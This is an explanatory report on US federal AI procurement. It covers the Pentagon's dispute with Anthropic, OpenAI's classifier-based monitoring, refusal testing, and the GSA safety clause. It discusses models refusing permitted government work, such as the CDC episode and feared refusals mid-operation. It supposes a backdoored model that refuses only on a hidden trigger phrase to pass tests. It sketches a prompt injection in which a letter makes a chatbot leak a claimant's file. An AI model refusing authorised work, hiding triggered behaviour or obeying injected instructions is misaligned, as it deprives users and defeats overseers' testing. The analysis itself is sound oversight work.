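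Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

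OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, after a few days of negotiation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed the deal. Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks, and in May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with more companies. Anthropic had meanwhile sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion based on a different law.

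### Named prohibitions and limits set by law

Anthropic wanted the contract to name the forbidden uses. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the sensitive uses to existing laws and Pentagon policies. In Tillipman's view, the main difference is who has the authority to interpret the limit. A vendor can object to a legal use if the contract prohibits it by name. If the limit is set by law, the Pentagon's lawyers interpret it first, and the vendor has to argue that they have misread it before it can object.

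Suppose those lawyers conclude that an agency may buy Americans' phone-location records from a data broker without a warrant, and an analyst then asks a model to reconstruct the daily movements of 200,000 people in one city. A contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans would plainly cover this. If the contract instead prohibits only what the law prohibits, the vendor would have to prove the lawyers wrong in a dispute long after the analyst had the results.

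Named prohibitions also cause problems. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than anyone can approve the shot, and they could kill the crew of an aircraft they misidentify. Whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare" depends on the definition, and a commander cannot wait for the parties to settle it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Even so, telephoning a supplier is a poor way to make a decision that may take seconds. The Pentagon also objected on principle, because elected officials answer to voters for military decisions and Anthropic's executives do not.

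OpenAI's first wording drew protests from employees and a boycott by users. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The preamble to this clause reads "consistent with applicable laws" and lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before they could use its services.

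The preamble has two readings. It may simply state that the ban is consistent with the law, in which case the ban applies independently of existing law and covers the analyst with the location records. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the analyst can continue. Tillipman thinks the narrower reading is more likely because the rest of the published language also defers to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, the amendment gives Americans little new protection, though it gives OpenAI grounds for a complaint under the contract if the Pentagon breaks the law.

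OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". That wording could matter most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons policy without asking Congress. It protects less against a new interpretation of an old statute, since the text stays the same.

A separate problem is that the word "intentionally" can make a breach depend on the officials' purpose. An intelligence unit might ask the model to summarise 500,000 messages from a foreign company's network, of which Americans wrote 2%. The model would then process 10,000 messages from Americans and might produce useful notes on some of them. The unit could truthfully say that its target was foreign, and under a purpose test there would be no breach, however many Americans appeared in the results. To prove a breach, the vendor would need evidence of what the officials intended, which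 is even harder to get than evidence of what they did.

Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or adding controls that treat those results as regulated events. For example, a contract could require a log entry and a review whenever the system produces a profile of an identifiable American. If the Pentagon let an auditor see the log, the auditor could count profiles and missing reviews without guessing at anyone's motives.

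### Who could see a breach

Anthropic had the clearer prohibitions, but almost no way to check whether the Pentagon followed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on Pentagon use as "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Only the government and the contractors running the platforms could notice a forbidden use.

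An unnamed Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the episode became part of the litigation. Michael cited the question as a reason for distrust. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. A vendor in this position risks its standing with the customer just by asking whether the customer is complying with the contract.

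After fighting with Iran began, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Amodei said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the campaign, including to identify targets. This is not evidence of a breach, because a human may have approved every target, but Anthropic had no way of finding out from its own systems.

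The Pentagon was much better placed to check the behaviour it cared about. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate the model independently. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the evaluation. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not dispute it and relied on it in its own arguments.

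### Enforcement by technical means

OpenAI tries to address the observation problem with a set of technical controls around the model, which it calls a safety stack. It says it keeps control of access, monitoring and enforcement, and that this arrangement lets it verify independently whether anyone has crossed its limits.

The first control is cloud-only deployment, in which the model stays on servers in a data centre and users send requests to it over a network. The vendor can therefore place software between the user and the model, and the military cannot simply copy the model onto a drone. A weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications cannot depend on a distant server. But cloud-only deployment does not rule out autonomous attacks, because a connected weapon could still receive its targets from the model.

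Classifiers, which are programs and often smaller AI models, then read the requests and answers and estimate how closely each resembles a forbidden use. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system can block the request or alert a person. OpenAI says it can run and update these classifiers itself. It also keeps staff with security clearances involved, because reviewers without clearance could not look at a flagged request on a classified network.

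| | Claude Gov before the ban | OpenAI's agreement, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on domestic surveillance | Named prohibition | Prohibition tied to existing law |
| Can the vendor monitor use? | No | Yes |
| Can the vendor enforce the limit technically? | No | Yes, through classifiers and control of access |
| Can the vendor cut off a deployed model? | No | Possibly, since it keeps control of access |

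Going by these descriptions, OpenAI accepted weaker wording but kept more practical power. Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation. The contract may remove OpenAI's right to do that, but a company that controls access and runs the filters has more technical ability to interrupt service than Anthropic had, which complicates the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The Pentagon appears to have trusted OpenAI not to use that ability against a lawful order.

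Classifiers also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the violations caught. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, ten of which break the limits. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate requests will flag nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 legitimate requests. If it blocks everything it flags, it blocks those legitimate requests too. If it only alerts reviewers, they have to find the nine violations among the false alarms, and by then the user may already have the answer.

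Each false alarm stops a commander from using the model in a lawful way that the contract allows. Tillipman asks which provision prevails when the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. In the January memo, the Pentagon preferred models without such constraints, which suggests it would favor "any lawful use". Altman seems to expect friction. He told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

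Contract documents that The Intercept obtained do not resolve the matter. A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's agreement contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. OpenAI's amendment also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. They might notice a forbidden use, but their job is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling colleagues without clearance about it.

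In two of the released documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. Both say that these were drafts the government released by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision. OpenAI adds that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The drafts are therefore evidence only of a proposal. The proposal does fit the January memo, and it would have been easy to enforce, because the Pentagon could send the model a set of requests and count the refusals.

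### The fear of a model that refuses

The Pentagon's concern about refusals is a serious one. A military unit that plans around a model may have no quick substitute if the model starts refusing requests during an attack. People could die because of the delay, and a later court judgment against the vendor would not help them. A Lawfare analysis published in the days after the ban accepted that there were real questions about vendor reliability with Claude, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

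In a four-page risk memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic had shown, and nobody had contradicted, that it could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivery. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon must test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one.

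That still leaves refusals the developer trains into the model before delivery. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or even negligent. The episode shows that rules designed for the public can obstruct a government specialist even when nobody at the vendor intends it.

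Testing can catch much of this. A program can recognise most refusals, so the Pentagon could check a limit of one refusal in 10,000 without thousands of hours of expert scoring. But a developer that wanted to deceive the Pentagon could train a model to refuse only when it encounters a rare phrase, and the model would pass every test that didn't include that phrase.

Trust in the developer therefore matters even to a buyer that tests well, but the same uncertainty applies to every company that sells such models. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a hidden change, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found wrongdoing. It based its case for treating Anthropic differently on the company's conduct and public statements.

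Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated the statute behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The Pentagon had not explained why less intrusive measures would fail. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the official negotiating with the company. Lin also noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. The ruling left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another company.

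The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to that decision go to a different court. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but considered the company's actions rather than its motives.

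Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion that the other statute requires a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require one, and that the Pentagon's judgement only had to be reasonable. The supporting evidence included a refusal to answer researchers at one agency and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as also requiring malicious intent.

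The two courts agree more than the results suggest. Lin mainly addressed the charge that Anthropic was a potential saboteur, while the appeals court asked whether a well-meaning vendor could supply a model that would refuse an order. Pre-deployment tests can provide useful evidence of whether a model would refuse. The Pentagon already had a testing programme and could measure refusals, but it did not base its decision on a measurement. The record before Lin contained no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate.

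The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not bar other federal agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the panel overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had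 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides asked that court to wait for the Washington ruling.

Neither side proved a breach of the original usage limits, and the exclusion was never a contractual remedy for one, but it still changes other vendors' incentives. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. The prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million. If similar treatment would cost a vendor $2 billion, even a 10% chance of it has an expected cost of $200 million. A vendor that cares only about profit would give up the usage limit, particularly if it could not detect a breach anyway.

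### Joint research in the released contracts

The public argument was about prohibitions, but the July 2025 agreements also committed the companies to work with the Pentagon to understand the technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon can share benchmark datasets for military tasks and brief the companies on missions and threats. The companies brief the Pentagon on model performance and likely developments, and comment on its plans for adopting AI.

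Shared benchmarks give a company's engineers realistic examples, which help them find failures early. A company that has never seen a military logistics problem cannot easily tell whether its model solves one, and public tests may have little to do with the Pentagon's work. An independent test would still need questions the company has not seen. If the Pentagon has 2,000 good questions, it might share 1,000 for development and hold back the rest. It would also have to avoid feedback detailed enough to reveal the hidden questions.

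The contracts also schedule exercises in risk forecasting and threat ideation, in which the companies predict what might go wrong with their next models and how adversaries might exploit AI. The stated purpose is to help the Pentagon avoid surprises and reduce the risks. Developers often know about new capabilities months before their customers do, so the Pentagon could use a forecast to prepare tests before a model arrives.

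Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts offer little evidence and favor speculative dangers that suit their own interests, and she would prefer independent assessments. A forecast is a form of self-attestation about a product that may not exist yet, and the buyer can hardly verify it when it is made. The Pentagon could keep the forecasts and compare them with later incidents. After a few model releases, it would at least know which companies had warned it about the problems that occurred.

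In the tabletop exercises, engineers and policy experts from the companies work through a simulated situation with Pentagon staff. An exercise might begin with an intelligence summary that contains an invented fact, and participants then consider who would notice and whether the planned attack would continue. Such an exercise can reveal that two offices each expect the other to check the model's answers, but it cannot show how often the model invents facts, because the organisers choose when the error occurs.

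Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics. Terms like these let Pentagon staff learn from people who know the models well, which a usage limit cannot do. They also make the department more dependent on its suppliers' view of the risks. An official who has learned about a model's weaknesses mainly from the developer may not think to test for one the developer didn't mention.

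### The Pentagon's own testers

The Pentagon can also check suppliers' claims through its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests of whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. In May 2025, about two months before the AI agreements, Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work. The military services still have their own test organisations, but the order roughly halved the central staff who check that work and can challenge a service that wants its programme to succeed.

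The January 2026 memo then listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding AI quickly. Tillipman quotes its judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument for speed is reasonable, because a test programme designed for a fighter aircraft can take years, by which time a language model is obsolete, and soldiers may also die waiting for a better tool. But to compare these risks, the department needs to know how imperfect a model is, and it learns that largely through testing.

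The checks on Claude covered an important part of the problem, but operational testing is broader because it includes the people using the system and their working conditions. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, where, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, it generated proposed targets for the Iran campaign. Suppose five of a model's 100 proposed targets are wrong. Analysts with plenty of time might catch four of the five, while analysts under pressure might catch only one and leave four bad targets in place. Testing the model alone would give a 5% error rate in both cases.

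On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a deadline for replacing Claude, giving the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The speed of OpenAI's negotiations does not show that anyone skipped testing, since the Pentagon can sign an agreement before it approves a model for use. But any later test was weakened because the department had already announced that Claude would go. A poor result for the replacement would have forced officials to delay the removal, accept the weaker model or leave users without one. The Washington Post also reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic withdrew it early.

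A useful evaluation would have given Claude and each candidate replacement the same unseen tasks, then had people score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If Claude made harmful errors in 1% of answers and a replacement made them in 2%, the Pentagon would need about 1,800 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten minutes per answer, scoring all 3,600 would take 600 hours, or three weeks for a team of five. The Pentagon could do that within 180 days even with a smaller testing office, though comparing complete targeting teams would take longer.

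## The US government's standard clause for buying language models

Civilian agencies also buy large language models, and few of them have test organisations like the Pentagon's. Many buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. On 19 October 2026, GSA clause 552.239-7001 took effect and gave these buyers a standard set of safety terms. The terms include information rights that an agency would otherwise have to negotiate, and a right for the government to run its own tests on the model.

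The clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A chatbot for benefits claimants would qualify, but a contractor's own use of a model to prepare its invoices would not. New GSA solicitations must include the clause, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation and plans formal rulemaking. Such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

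### From the March draft to the final text

GSA published the first draft of its clause on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. These terms would have brought the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand into civilian purchasing.

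The draft banned refusals but did not require vendors to retrain the model or change its weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Suppose a public health official asks how a pathogen spreads through a ventilation system and gets a refusal. If a filter around the model blocked the question, the vendor could switch the filter off for that agency. If the refusal came from the model's training, the vendor might be unable to remove it without retraining. The official sees the same refusal either way, so the agency could easily count refusals but would need the vendor's help to tell which of them broke the contract.

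The draft also banned foreign AI systems, including any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Few buyers could have checked the origin of every component in a commercial product, and many vendors would have struggled to do so.

After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) shows that this version contained neither the refusal ban nor the broad licence. A preference for American systems replaced the ban on foreign ones, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA held a listening session in July, received more than 75 comments over the summer, and issued the final text on 28 September.

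Without the "any lawful" licence, a vendor's usage policy can still restrict a civilian agency where the policy does not conflict with the clause. Where they conflict, the clause prevails because it still sits in the highest tier of the contract, above the vendor's commercial agreements (Mondaq, 2026). A licence that disclaims all promises about accuracy therefore cannot cancel the clause's accuracy duty, though it could cancel a promise that an agency had put in the specification.

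### The "unbiased AI principles"

In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) passed that guidance on to its contracting officers in a May letter that took effect immediately.

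The March draft turned the principles into contract duties. Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful, acknowledged uncertainty, and was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". They could not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into its answers. If an agency terminated the contract for cause over these principles, the vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system.

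Neutrality is hard to score because reviewers can judge the same answer differently. Suppose an official asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, a question on which economists disagree. One reviewer might praise an answer that sets out both positions, while another might call it evasive or object to the order of the positions. Without an agreed scoring rule, a vendor cannot know before signing whether its product complies.

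The same uncertainty affects people who want the government to enforce the order. A coalition of civil society groups warned the budget office that buying or deploying Grok, xAI's model, violates the order. A member of one of those groups argued in Lawfare that the administration says it is concerned about ideological bias but seems to accept certain biases in practice. An agreed test would let both sides examine the same answers, though it would not end the political argument.

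The final clause replaces most of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman, whose reaction gave FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* its title, says in the article that the change reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". GSA could not abandon the principles entirely because the executive order still applies. It removed the list of principles from the clause, but vendors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to them on request.

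The government also kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but says she does not know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could call content ideological to justify refusing to work with a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks an official could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a vendor, but he considers the final text less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts.

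### What the final terms require

| Term | What the vendor must do | Who would notice a breach | Does noticing it take testing capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Use reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective | Users see individual errors, and the vendor knows how hard it tried | Yes, and evidence about the vendor's work |
| Human oversight | Provide commercially reasonable means to oversee, intervene and trace | Staff who use the system | Only if the control exists but works badly |
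| Recorded steps | Provide a summary of the steps the system records | Staff who look for the summary | Only if the summary is there but wrong |
| Notice of changes | Announce material changes and report harmful ones | The vendor, or an agency that repeats its tests | Usually |
| 72-hour reports | Report known material violations and security incidents | Usually the vendor first | Often, or security monitoring |
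| Automated assessments | Allow the government to test the model | Officials who cannot run their test | Not to notice a denial of access, but yes to use the right |
| Suspension | Accept that the government may stop using the model at any time | The agency | No |
| Decommissioning costs | Pay them after termination for cause, up to 25% of the order | The agency, when a bill goes unpaid | Not for the bill, but often for the termination |

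The accuracy term is a promise about effort, so it is harder to enforce than a promise about results. Suppose the benefits agency tests its chatbot and finds harmful errors in 3% of answers. Under the earlier promise of at most 1%, this could prove a breach. Under the GSA clause, the vendor can answer that it used current benefits rules, tested the product before release and corrected the errors it found. The agency then has to show that a reasonable vendor would have done more. It could start by giving two comparable products the same questions. If both made errors in only 1% of answers, that would count against the vendor, but the agency would still need evidence about what the vendor did differently. An agency that wants to hold its vendor to a particular error rate should write that rate into its order.

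Human oversight is easier to check at a basic level. According to MeriTalk, the vendor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did. A caseworker can see whether there is a button to stop a letter before it goes out. Whether that button prevents harm depends on the workload. If a chatbot drafts 1,000 letters a day and one official reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, the official has less than 30 seconds for each letter and may approve most of the bad ones, even though the vendor has complied with the clause.

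The requirement to summarize recorded steps applies to systems that search for documents, reason in stages or take actions. The summary must be available through a documented programming interface and through the user interface if there is one. The March draft also required the reasons for choosing one model over another, and complete attribution of sources with links and excerpts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected to the June version in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that companies that build on another firm's model cannot guarantee disclosure of the model's intermediate steps.

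Even the reduced version could help an agency without testers. If the summary shows that the chatbot based its answer on a 2023 housing rule, a caseworker who knows the rule changed in 2025 can spot the problem without any knowledge of machine learning. But the clause covers only the steps that the system records, so the summary will contain little if the system records little. The clause also does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

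Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes several deadlines for reporting changes. The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model. If another company supplies the model and decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning this. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the contractor must report, within seven days, a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful.

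An agency can often tell that a vendor has replaced a model, because the model's name or the style of its answers changes. It is much less likely to notice that the rate of harmful errors has risen from 1% to 2%, and the vendor may not know either. In the March draft, the seven-day reporting period started when the vendor identified the problem, so a vendor that tested every update would have had more to report than one that tested none. An agency can partly correct this by asking for the vendor's test results with every notice of a change, which would also reveal when nobody has checked the new version.

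The March draft also required vendors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a new model before withdrawing the old one, so that agencies would have time to do their own checking. The overlap was to be at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. One official working full time would need more than three weeks to score 800 answers, so 30 days would be just enough for that test and 15 would be too few. The final clause requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to a successor when another company retires the model.

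The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. It must also report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it has resolved the problem, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a letter uploaded to the benefits chatbot and get the chatbot to reveal another claimant's file. The vendor could find this in its logs long before the claimant learns of it. The duty to report violations is weaker because a vendor that avoids looking for them may never gain the knowledge that triggers the deadline.

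The right to suspend a model is useful to a buyer that cannot test it. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance issues, so the vendor could dispute whether there were any. The final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". If a chatbot tells five claimants to ignore an appeal deadline, the agency can switch it off that afternoon and investigate later. Anex-Ries welcomed the firmer wording because AI tools can behave unexpectedly. Suspension is harder in practice for an agency that has closed its call centre, because it has no other way to answer claimants in the meantime.

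The financial remedy is more limited, because after a termination for cause the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The March draft had no cap, and the June version left the contracting officer to set one, according to PilieroMazza (2026). On a $10 million order the limit is $2.5 million, so if moving the data, retraining staff and running two systems side by side costs $4 million, the agency bears at least $1.5 million. If a vendor saves $2 million by cutting corners, a $2.5 million penalty deters it only if the chance of having to pay is at least 80%. The agency also has to justify terminating for cause, which again raises the problem of proving a breach.

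### Government data and what its use reveals

Some of the clause's strictest terms limit what vendors may do with government information. Vendors may not use it to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly authorises this. An agency would find a breach very hard to detect, because the training takes place on the vendor's computers. It could plant a few invented facts that exist nowhere else in its prompts, then later ask the vendor's public model about them. If the model repeated one, the agency would have good evidence of a breach, but a failure to repeat them would be only weak evidence of compliance, because models don't reproduce everything in their training data.

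Information about how the government uses a model can also be sensitive, even if the vendor never reads a prompt. If one agency's questions about a mining company rise from ten a week to 2,000, the increase may reveal an investigation. The June draft protected "government usage context" without defining it, and an August article in Lawfare argued that the government's data protections depended on that definition. At the July listening session, Tillipman proposed asking whether information comes from government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could learn the same thing by combining records. The final definition closely resembles her test. It clarifies what the vendor has promised to protect, but an agency still relies mainly on the vendor's records to learn whether the vendor kept that promise.

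### Contractors that did not build the model

BSA, a software industry group, objected that most of the duties in the June draft concerned measures that only the model's original developer controls, rather than companies that build on the model. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed several of the June changes but called the obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they may not know that a government contractor is using their models.

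The final clause ties the duties more closely to data. A contractor must pass the applicable requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. Nvidia had argued for this approach during the summer. The contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It may rely on their attestations and existing security certificates, as Legal 500 explains.

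This gives the agency one company to hold responsible when three firms might otherwise blame one another. It can also lead the contractor to use the developer's own claims as evidence. Suppose the developer tells the contractor that an update did not weaken any safeguards, and the contractor repeats this to the agency. The agency then has two assurances, but nobody outside the developer has tested the update. A contractor that runs its own tests before passing on the claim gives the agency much stronger evidence, and an agency could reward that when it compares bids.

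Industry's objections are partly right. A small integrator cannot inspect a leading developer's training process. If a contract requires it to, the integrator will either leave the market or sign anyway and hope that no problem arises. But every integrator can test the product it sells. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements in the final text but still thought that parts of it could discourage companies from selling to the government.

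### Who could run the assessments

The right to test may be the clause's most valuable term. The final clause lets the government run "automated assessments" of the model, FedScoop reports, and decide what they measure, including bias, truthfulness and safety. Commercial purchasing rules make it difficult to obtain a vendor's technical information, but these tests do not require it, because an agency can send questions to the model and study the answers.

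The more detailed March draft let the government test the system its employees were actually using, at any time and with its own benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and scoring rules). The vendor had to supply the tools and interfaces to run them automatically. The government owned the questions and methods and did not have to reveal them. A test on these terms would qualify as independent, provided the vendor did not work out the questions from its own logs. That is a real risk with a hosted model, so a careful tester would replace some of the questions after every run.

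Vendors wanted more openness. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give vendors time to correct problems. Vendors need to know what counts as a failure, particularly for something as vague as ideological content. The government could publish the topics and scoring rules but keep the questions secret. The June draft took a similar approach to failed tests by having the government disclose enough for the vendor to fix the problem.

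Automation greatly reduces the work. A program can send thousands of questions overnight, and a second language model can grade the replies against reference answers. The grader will also make mistakes. Suppose an agency runs 30,000 questions and 300 of the answers (1%) contain harmful errors. The grader catches 90% of those errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers.

| | Answers | Flagged by the grader |
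|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 300 | 270 |
| Good answers | 29,700 | 594 |
| Total | 30,000 | 864 |

The grader's raw result is an error rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true figure, so a vendor would easily discredit it. If officials recheck only the 864 flagged answers at ten minutes each, they need 144 hours instead of 5,000 and can confirm 270 errors. That shows an error rate of at least 0.9% on the test. This shortcut works well for proving that a vendor made too many errors. To show that a vendor made few enough, the agency would also have to check a sample of unflagged answers, because the 30 missed errors are among the unflagged ones.

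The agency therefore still needs people, though not necessarily many machine-learning specialists. Benefits experts have to write the questions, establish the correct answers and review the flagged replies. Somebody has to connect the test to the model and make sure the test runs on the version in use. A statistician should decide how many questions are enough. A small agency could borrow the last two people from another office, but it would have trouble finding benefits experts there who know its rules.

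The March draft did not name an office to do this work. It gave the right to "the Government", which it defined as any entity authorised to buy through GSA. A central team could run common tests for everyone, perhaps on USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out AI models, and each agency could add questions about its own work. Otherwise, 40 agencies could buy the same model and each assume that another had tested it. Anex-Ries said he hoped GSA had done enough to prepare the staff who would implement the clause.

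The European Union's updated model contractual clauses, which public buyers can attach to their own contracts, put more of the testing on the supplier than the US clause does. The supplier of a high-risk system must test it before delivery, test it in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and cooperate with audits. Testing in the buyer's environment can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, such as a chatbot being unable to read the agency's older files, but the supplier still has an interest in a good result. The EU clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so the buyer should use that contract to settle what extra tests will cost and what happens after a failure.

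The Australian government's model clauses are also wording for officials to select and adapt, so an Australian agency's rights to testing and audit depend on an official thinking to include them and negotiating who will pay. American officials don't need to take that step with GSA's clause, but under the March draft the vendor supplied only the connection, and the government had to write the questions, run them and check the answers. An agency with no budget for that work might learn more from a test the supplier runs in the agency's offices, with the agency's caseworkers watching.

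## Project Maven and twelve other federal AI purchases

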